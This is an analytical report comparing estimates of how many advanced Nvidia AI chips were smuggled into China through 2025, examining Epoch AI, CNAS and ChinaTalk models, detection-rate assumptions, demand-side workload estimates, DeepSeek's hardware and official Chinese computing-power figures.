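The published median is about 140,000 chips. The simulation also includes the cloud-company route, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Grunewald and Fist thought there was a 75% chance that dealers were the only route smugglers used on a large scale, a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. ChinaTalk gives the 90% interval as roughly 17,500 to 780,000 chips.

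The number of dealers is fairly well supported, because The Wall Street Journal and the researchers' own search both found about 70. The evidence for sales per dealer is much weaker. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year, the bottom of the simulation's range. If every dealer sold 200, the total would be about 15,000 chips a year.

The estimate depends heavily on how much dealers sell beyond what reporters typically saw. Grunewald and Fist cite single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few deals that size could easily exceed the sales of dozens of small dealers. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, and that their model focuses on how smuggling could succeed and probably understates how hard it is. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, thought smugglers had brought in only "tens of thousands"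 of high-performance chips in 2024.

### Epoch AI's version of the dealer model

Epoch AI used the same approach for the half of its April 2026 estimate that it calls resale, and added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. If dealers handle 82% of the trade, their 118,000 chips imply a total of 144,000 (118,000 ÷ 0.82).

It also changed how the simulation draws sales figures. If each run uses one average for all dealers, the median result is close to 75.5 times 1,565, or about 118,000 chips. If each dealer gets a separate draw, nearly every run includes a few very large dealers, who raise the average to about 2,700 chips and the total to about 200,000, or nearly 250,000 with direct purchases. Epoch AI considers the first method's results unrealistically spread out and the second's unrealistically narrow, so it uses a compromise. The same evidence on dealers can therefore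 give a median of 144,000 or almost 250,000, depending on how the sales figures are drawn.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 dealers because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much larger dealers, selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year, while the H20 restriction was in force, because Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Across 2024 and 2025, the resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

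### From known cases to a total

The other half of Epoch AI's estimate starts from the 282,000 H100e in its list of alleged diversions. The Super Micro and Megaspeed entries make up about 90% of that. Neither amount is certain to have reached China, so the simulation draws a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion for Super Micro, and between zero and 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, typically 20%. With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

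| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: 75% of 141,000 | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 | 55,500 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Total before the general discount | 191,250 |
| Total after the 20% discount | 153,000 |

The last step is to divide by the detection rate. If it is 25%, the 153,000 H100e are a quarter of the true total:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of about 530,000. A calculation from midpoints won't match a simulation exactly, and the 15% difference here is small compared with the effect of changing the detection rate.

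| Detection rate | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The published 90% interval for this half is 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as the range of estimates produced by lowering the rate from 80% to 10%. Better evidence on individual cases would therefore do little to narrow the interval.

Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but an endnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The endnote is probably closer to what the simulation used, because the geometric mean of 10% and 60% is 24.5%, while that of 10% and 80% is 28%. The choice of upper limit mostly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate.

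### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate, and based it partly on studies of other crimes, which estimate that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these crimes better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud, and because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The Super Micro indictment, for example, covered two years of purchases.

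This is a reasonable argument that the rate is higher than for drugs, but it doesn't show that the rate is 25% rather than 10% or 50%. Tax agencies can audit taxpayers at random to find out how much evasion their normal checks miss, but nobody has yet done something similar for AI chips.

A single detection rate also fits poorly with a trade that includes both small dealers and huge schemes. Suppose investigators have found half of the chips in schemes as large as Super Micro and Megaspeed, but only 5% of the chips in smaller cases. The total would be 738,000 H100e, and almost two thirds of it would come from the smaller cases, which are the least documented part of the trade. If investigators have found 10% of the chips in smaller cases instead, the total falls to 498,000 H100e.

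The chance of detection also depends on who is looking. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced in trade records contained fewer than 500 H100e, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimated total. Prosecutors and reporters with inside sources found far more.

The detection rate also makes the model hard to update. The EarthMade case, which became public after the April list, might add 12,000 H100e. If a researcher adds it and leaves the rate at 25%, the total rises by 38,000 H100e after the 20% discount. But if the allegations are true, those servers had reached China by 2024, so the model's estimate of undiscovered chips already included them. Their discovery is therefore at least as much a reason to raise the detection rate as to raise the total.

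Random inspections could replace the guess with a measurement. CNAS proposed in 2023 that the US government keep a registry of exported chips and ask owners to produce a random sample at short notice. If 10,000 chips out of a million had gone missing, the number of inspections needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one would be:

ln(1 − 0.90) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) ≈ 229

If 1% of chips were missing, a random sample of 229 would have only a 10% chance of including none of the missing ones. Estimating the missing share takes a larger sample. If 3% were missing, inspecting 2,000 chips would reveal about 60 missing and give an estimated range of roughly 2.4% to 3.6%, far more precise than any current model provides.

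### Averaging the two halves

Epoch AI takes a weighted average of its two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on known cases because indictments give specific quantities. The result, the most widely cited figure for smuggling, is a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
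| Known cases and detection rate | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 9 |
| Dealers and sales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 10 |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 |

The combined median is closer to the dealer estimate, even though that estimate has less weight. Both estimates occasionally produce very high totals, which raise an average more than very low totals lower it.

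The narrower interval is harder to justify. Averaging the two estimates reduces uncertainty if their errors are unrelated, and a rough reconstruction suggests that the published range relies on this assumption. Weighting the estimate from cases at 60% and the estimate from dealers at 40%, with unrelated errors, gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million. If the two estimates always erred in the same direction, the median would be about 600,000 and the interval 200,000 to 1.9 million.

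The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. The number of dealers in Shenzhen has little to do with how many smugglers prosecutors catch, so it is fair to narrow the range somewhat. But the two halves share evidence. Five deals, totaling only about 9,000 chips, appear on both lists. More importantly, the servers in the Financial Times investigation may have come from the Super Micro scheme. A wrong guess about how many smuggled chips were Blackwells could also distort both halves.

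Epoch AI also says it is almost certain that smugglers brought in more than 300,000 H100e. That seems too confident, because the allegations total about 153,000 after Epoch's own discounts, and its estimate from known cases allows for totals as low as 180,000.

Evidence published since April doesn't establish where in the interval the total lies. In September, Epoch AI reported the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. Even if smuggled chips explain the entire gap, they would come to at most about 116,000 H100e, which is compatible with a total near either end of the interval.

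### How one indictment changed ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought a total of 452,000 H100e into China. For 2024, it used the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. For 2025, it ran its own simulation that accounted for the H20 restriction, the arrival of Blackwell chips and the Financial Times report. Its median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000.

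ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment. When the charges became public, ChinaTalk raised the lower limit in its simulation, and the median rose by 30%. The change was reasonable, since a simulation shouldn't allow totals below the amount already known, but another case of that size could raise the estimate by a similar amount.

ChinaTalk's interval for 2024 and 2025 combined, 193,500 to 1,345,000, probably overstates the uncertainty because it adds up the low ends and the high ends of its parts. The interval for China's total does the same, but the problem is smaller here because many of the same dealers were active in both years. A researcher who misjudged their sales in 2024 would probably misjudge them in 2025 as well.

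### Disagreement about chips and disagreement about computing power

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e is 46% higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, but their chip counts are closer. The next table uses Epoch AI's reconstruction of the ChinaTalk and CNAS models, so its CNAS median is slightly below the published 140,000.

| Year and model | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
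| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

For 2024, the chip mixes differ in their share of older chips. About a third of the smuggled chips in the CNAS model are A100s, worth 0.32 H100e each, while Epoch AI assumes about a sixth. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 chips as H100s or H200s, which added about 37,000 H100e that the CNAS model doesn't support.

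For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree about what share of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100e and every other chip as 1, Epoch AI's average of 1.71 H100e per chip implies that nearly half were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 implies about 30%.

If Epoch AI had used the other models' chip mix, its chip counts would give 128,000 H100e for 2024 and 404,000 for 2025. Its combined figure for the two years would then exceed the others' by 117,000 H100e instead of 224,000. So nearly half of the gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled rather than how many.

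The evidence on Blackwells' share of smuggled chips is mixed. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after model in the spring of 2025, but only 28 of the nearly 400 servers that The New York Times traced in China contained Blackwells. Those servers belonged to one business network and some may be older purchases, so they are weak evidence about the whole market. Smugglers had few Blackwells before April, so an even split between Blackwells and Hoppers over the full year is possible only if Blackwells outsold Hoppers from April on.

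Epoch AI also publishes the total by quarter. For 2024, it divided the year's total in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, rather than using observed shipments. This puts 18% of the smuggling in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The steady rise in 2024 therefore reflects Nvidia's output and can't show whether a particular enforcement action worked.

### How the 2023 forecasts fared

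The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were much too low. The CNAS researchers gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, and their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high. The current estimates for 2025, 216,000 and 280,000 chips, are about 40 to 50 times Grunewald and Aird's central forecast and above the top of its 95% interval.

Scoring a forecast against another model is not entirely fair, especially when some of the same people worked on both, but the court evidence also suggests that the forecast was too low. The Super Micro group allegedly sent $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks. Those servers held some 12,000 to 16,000 chips, two to three times the central forecast for all of 2025.

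One reason for the error is that the rules changed. Grunewald and Aird expected almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s if Chinese companies could buy enough A800s and H800s. Two weeks after they published, the United States moved to bar sales of the A800 and H800 to China. They also expected shell companies to place small orders to avoid attention, but the shell company working for the Chinese appliance maker ordered 2,400 H100s at once.

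The forecast for 2023 has held up better. Reports from that year describe sales of tens of chips, which fits a total in the hundreds. The EarthMade case could raise that total, because prosecutors say the company's $300 million of shipments began in 2023. If $100 million worth shipped that year, it would be about 2,900 chips, well above the central guess but inside the 95% interval of 25 to 5,000.

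Grunewald and Aird's description of the cloud route also proved accurate. They expected each front company to buy 1,000 to 60,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. Company-1 in the Super Micro case bought roughly 29,000 to 40,000 a year, and prosecutors say most of its servers went to China. Megaspeed's missing chips make up 37% of its recorded imports, though nobody has shown where they are.

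In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that smugglers had used both dealers and cloud companies on a large scale in 2024. That estimate now looks too low, because within a year two Southeast Asian companies that bought servers in bulk accounted for about 90% of Epoch AI's list. The list doesn't prove that bulk buying was the main route, since big buyers are easier to notice and many of these purchases date from 2025.

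### Smuggled chips in China's total

ChinaTalk adds smuggling to three other sources of computing power to reach its total of 2.8 million H100e.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
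| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Remote access is the largest item and the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it with another simulation, which starts from known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The multiplier has the same weakness as the detection rate.

Excluding computing power it accesses remotely, China has about 1.8 million H100e, a quarter of it from smuggled chips. Using Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled raises that share to a third. The ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval give shares of 17% and 54%, so it is possible that most of the computing power inside China arrived illegally.

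The Chinese-made chips are mainly Huawei's. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which together provide more than three quarters of the domestic total. The chip counts come largely from company reports, but ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always deliver their advertised speed. If they fall short, smuggled Nvidia chips provide a larger share of the computing power developers can use.

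Legal and smuggled imports have about equal computing power, though far more chips were imported legally. Nvidia sold about 1.9 million chips to China legally, most of them the weaker H20s, while the combined estimate from the CNAS and ChinaTalk models is about 380,000 smuggled chips.

For 2024 alone, Grunewald and Fist tried to account for how developers use each chip. They assumed that an H100 reaches 40% of its peak speed in training but only 12% when running a model, and that an H20 reaches 60% and 80%. On that basis, they estimated that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year (90% interval 1% to 40%) and about 6% of the capacity for running models (1% to 30%).

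Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips to the 441,000 H100e of legal Nvidia sales puts China's Nvidia holdings at about 0.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. Using Epoch AI's estimate instead puts them at about 1.1 million. On April 30, 2026, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its public data on who owns the world's AI chips, which also includes figures derived from company accounts. The sales figures are typically uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in each direction, and the smuggling estimate by a factor of about 2.4.

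## Working backward from what Chinese companies run

Chinese companies release AI models, report how many people use them and sometimes disclose how long they trained them. From this information, a researcher can estimate how much computation it took to train and run the models, and how many chips that would require. Other estimates start from chips sold, shipped or smuggled, so this method offers a check on them.

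### From tokens to chips

In April 2026, a day after its supply-side count of 2.8 million H100e, ChinaTalk published a demand-side estimate by Nick Corvino that came to almost the same number. It starts from tokens, the word-fragments that models read and write. OpenAI had reported that about 200 organizations each used more than a trillion of its tokens a year, and that about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Corvino assumed that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour:

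(200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion) ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 41,000 H100e

Corvino added rough guesses for OpenAI's competitors and put Chinese business use at 40% of the American level, or about 50,000 H100e. This is the largest item in the estimate for serving users, and Corvino thinks it could be from 20,000 to 70,000. Recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos for Douyin users, add 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems add 45,000, the figure Corvino is least confident in. With chatbots, video generation and other uses, the total is 237,000 H100e running around the clock.

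Corvino doesn't convert tokens to chips at the same rate for every item. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only 1,000 H100e. At the rate used for businesses, they would need nearly 16,000. Casual users may well get smaller, cheaper models, but the difference is a factor of 16. Using the business rate for them would raise the 237,000 estimate by only about 6%.

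For training, Corvino started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised that figure by half to allow for underreporting. Estimates for 20 companies and state bodies, plus video models, self-driving and research, bring the national total to 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 71 times the adjusted V3 figure. If training chips are used for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, each provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

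| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Busy serving users at any moment | 237,000 |
| Installed for serving, if 55% are busy | 431,000 |
| With the training chips added | 558,000 |
| All chips, after dividing by 20% | 2.8 million |

### The last division

The final step multiplies the estimate by five because ChinaTalk puts the share of China's chips in use at any given moment at 20%, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%. The total is 1.9 million H100e at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

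But the 558,000 is not the number of chips doing something at a given moment. It already includes idle serving chips, because of the division by 55%, and training chips that sit unused for eight months a year. On average, 298 million training hours a year keep about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 that serve users gives 271,000, and dividing that by 20% gives:

271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.36 million H100e

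The range becomes 0.9 to 2.7 million. The published total of 2.8 million would mean fewer than 10% of the chips were busy, which is just outside ChinaTalk's own range.

The calculation could work if the 20% is the share of chips that companies have put into service, but then four fifths of the total, or more than 2 million H100e, would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes some waste on the mainland, where companies and local governments rushed to buy chips, many of which ended up in scattered, poor-quality data centers without customers. Still, that many idle chips would be hard to reconcile with the market of April 2026, when the price of old A100 servers had tripled. Companies also don't usually rent chips abroad and leave them unused.

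The same assumption inflates ChinaTalk's scenarios for the end of 2026. If token use grew fivefold, in line with the worldwide trend, ChinaTalk's method, which holds the idle share constant, would put China's stock at about 11 million H100e. That is more than half of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world. But by ChinaTalk's own figures, fivefold growth would need about 2.3 million installed H100e, less than the stock it estimated China already had.

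### Evidence or luck

The two ChinaTalk researchers didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither could have copied the other. But Corvino warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The two estimates were also very likely to agree from the start. The supply-side interval runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, and any value between about 12% and 31% in the last step would have put the demand-side result inside it. The result was almost exactly 2.8 million partly because the last step used the round figure of 20%. If the idle chips are counted only once, the central demand-side estimate falls below the interval.

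Rented chips weaken the comparison further. Both totals include them, since a Chinese chatbot needs the same computation whether it runs in Beijing or Johor. The supply-side total therefore depends on a guess of about 1 million H100e for remote access. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts that figure between 670,000 and 9 million, and says the low end is more likely if press reports are accurate. The supply-side total would be 2.5 million at the low end and nearly 11 million at the high end.

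ChinaTalk hoped to use demand to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e it counts inside China from the published demand figure leaves about a million, but subtracting the same amount from 1.36 million gives a negative number. The match is therefore mostly luck and adds almost no support to the supply-side count.

### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and its 50,000

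The best-known argument about a single company's chips is about DeepSeek. In its V3 report, published in December 2024, DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The run used 2.788 million chip-hours, so it would have taken about 57 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

A month later, SemiAnalysis published a far higher number in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The firm believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which also used them for trading. High-Flyer had bought another 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls.

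The two numbers are compatible, because 2,048 chips were used to train one model and 50,000 is an estimate of all the chips the two companies could use. A developer also needs chips to test ideas, including ones that fail, and to serve customers. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could in principle have supplied V3's training chip-hours in six days.

Some people then turned the 50,000 into something it wasn't. Alexandr Wang, at the time the head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper family, and gives the breakdown with 30,000 H20s. In computing power the difference is large:

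10,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

The A100s add about 3,200. Wang's version therefore doubled the computing power that SemiAnalysis had estimated for the Hoppers.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is uncertain. At $30,000 for an H100 or H800 and $12,000 for an H20 or A100, the 60,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion. The firm says it is confident only that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent more than $500 million on chips, and $500 million is less than half that cost. The H100s matter most for counting smuggled chips. Heise online describes them as coming from the gray market, but SemiAnalysis says the companies' chips are in several places, and any H100s outside China would not count toward China's holdings.

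The evidence for DeepSeek's H800s is stronger. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, cited records in January 2026 showing that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. DeepSeek could have bought those chips legally until October 2023.

### The Blackwell claims

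From December 2025 the argument shifted to Blackwell chips. The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled ones, and Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it followed up every tip, according to ICTbusiness' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

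The government did not follow this with a public case. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) reports that the reason given for listing DeepSeek was its support for China's military and intelligence services. A listing on that ground would not have confirmed any smuggling.

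Technical evidence came on November 12 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who examined the weights of published models (the numbers that training adjusts). Training starts from random values, which leave faint traces in the finished model. Their pattern depends partly on the chip's number of processor cores, which is 148 in a B200 or B300 and 152 in the related GB200 and GB300. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that the traces in DeepSeek's V3 match Hopper chips, while those in its two V4 models, released in April 2026, match Blackwell chips, as do those in recent models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

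The method is convincing. It gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and DePue reproduced the traces of the smaller V4 model on a Blackwell. The traces identify only the chip that created the starting values, but a company would have little reason to create them on a Blackwell and then train on something else, so the official was right about the chip.

DePue also estimated how many chips each run needed. Training takes about six operations for every parameter in use and every token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. An H800 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, of which DePue assumes a developer achieves 35%:

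6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ (0.35 × 990 trillion) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.6 million hours

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours, so the formula works well when the inputs are known. Unemployment Labs estimates that the V4 models together use 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells. Its best estimates for the five models it sized, from four companies, total 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells, or about 16,500 to 23,000 H100e. These estimates count only chips in use for particular runs, so the companies probably hold several times as many, as DeepSeek did in 2025.

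No one has proven where the chips are. DePue's method can't locate them, and *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, points out that they may be in data centers abroad, where using them may have been legal. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies buy the chips through foreign subsidiaries. Reporters found restricted servers in Inner Mongolia late in the year, but at companies linked to Megaspeed's founder. The case that DeepSeek's own Blackwells are in China still rests on one unnamed official and The Information's anonymous sources.

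### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes figures for the whole country's "intelligent computing power," meaning computing power for AI. The National Data Administration put it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, according to a Xinhua report by 高 (2026), *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, so an H100 provides about 0.99:

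1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100s

That is fairly close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China. However, Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed twice as high, for models in which half of the numbers are zeros. If data centers reported that speed, the estimate for their Nvidia chips should be halved. It is also unclear whether the published total includes graphics cards, or whether owners of smuggled servers reported them.

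Even a clear total would include chips of every make, not only Nvidia's. Subtracting ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips, 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, leaves 500,000 to 1.05 million for foreign ones. Legal Nvidia chips account for 441,000 of those, so smuggled chips and AMD's make up the remaining 60,000 to 600,000 or so. The National Data Administration also counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips each, which together must hold at least 420,000 chips, but their make is unknown.

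A second agency, the industry ministry, put China's intelligent computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops (1.882 million petaflops) at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). If the two agencies count the same way, China added the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s in three months, a third of all the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count. Legal Nvidia imports were close to zero at the time. Chinese factories may have sped up, but it seems at least as likely that the agencies count differently.

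Official figures for total computing power are also easy to mistake for AI computing power. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives the province 88.29 exaflops in total, of which 65.51 is "intelligent." Using the total would overstate the province's AI computing power by 35%.

### A minimum that legal chips already exceed

Workload estimates are most useful for ruling out totals that are far too low. ChinaTalk's minimum of 558,000 H100e doesn't depend on the doubtful last division. Without recommendation systems, surveillance and the other poorly documented uses, the minimum would still be about 420,000. If Chinese companies had only 100,000 H100e, including rented chips, it would be hard to explain how they serve hundreds of millions of users.

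The minimum doesn't require smuggling, though, because legal Nvidia chips and Chinese-made ones provide about 1.35 million H100e, more than twice as much. Training depends more on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI concluded from Chinese job postings that Chinese developers often serve models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them. But the A100s, A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold legally come to about 217,000 H100e, which is also more than the 128,000 that ChinaTalk thinks training needs.

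Very high totals are harder to exclude. Сизов says Epoch AI estimated that about 2 million advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025. This is probably a mistake, since Epoch AI's April model gives about 450,000 chips for those years, and the trade comparison the article links to found a gap equivalent to roughly 100,000. But if 2 million chips had been diverted, each equivalent to one H100, China's total including rented chips would be about 4.4 million H100e, which is well within ChinaTalk's demand-side range.

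A workload also doesn't reveal which company made the chips that ran it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs do about as much arithmetic as 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells. Developers often don't say which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. DePue's method can identify some of these undisclosed chips, but the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same traces, so it can't distinguish legally sold Hoppers from smuggled ones.
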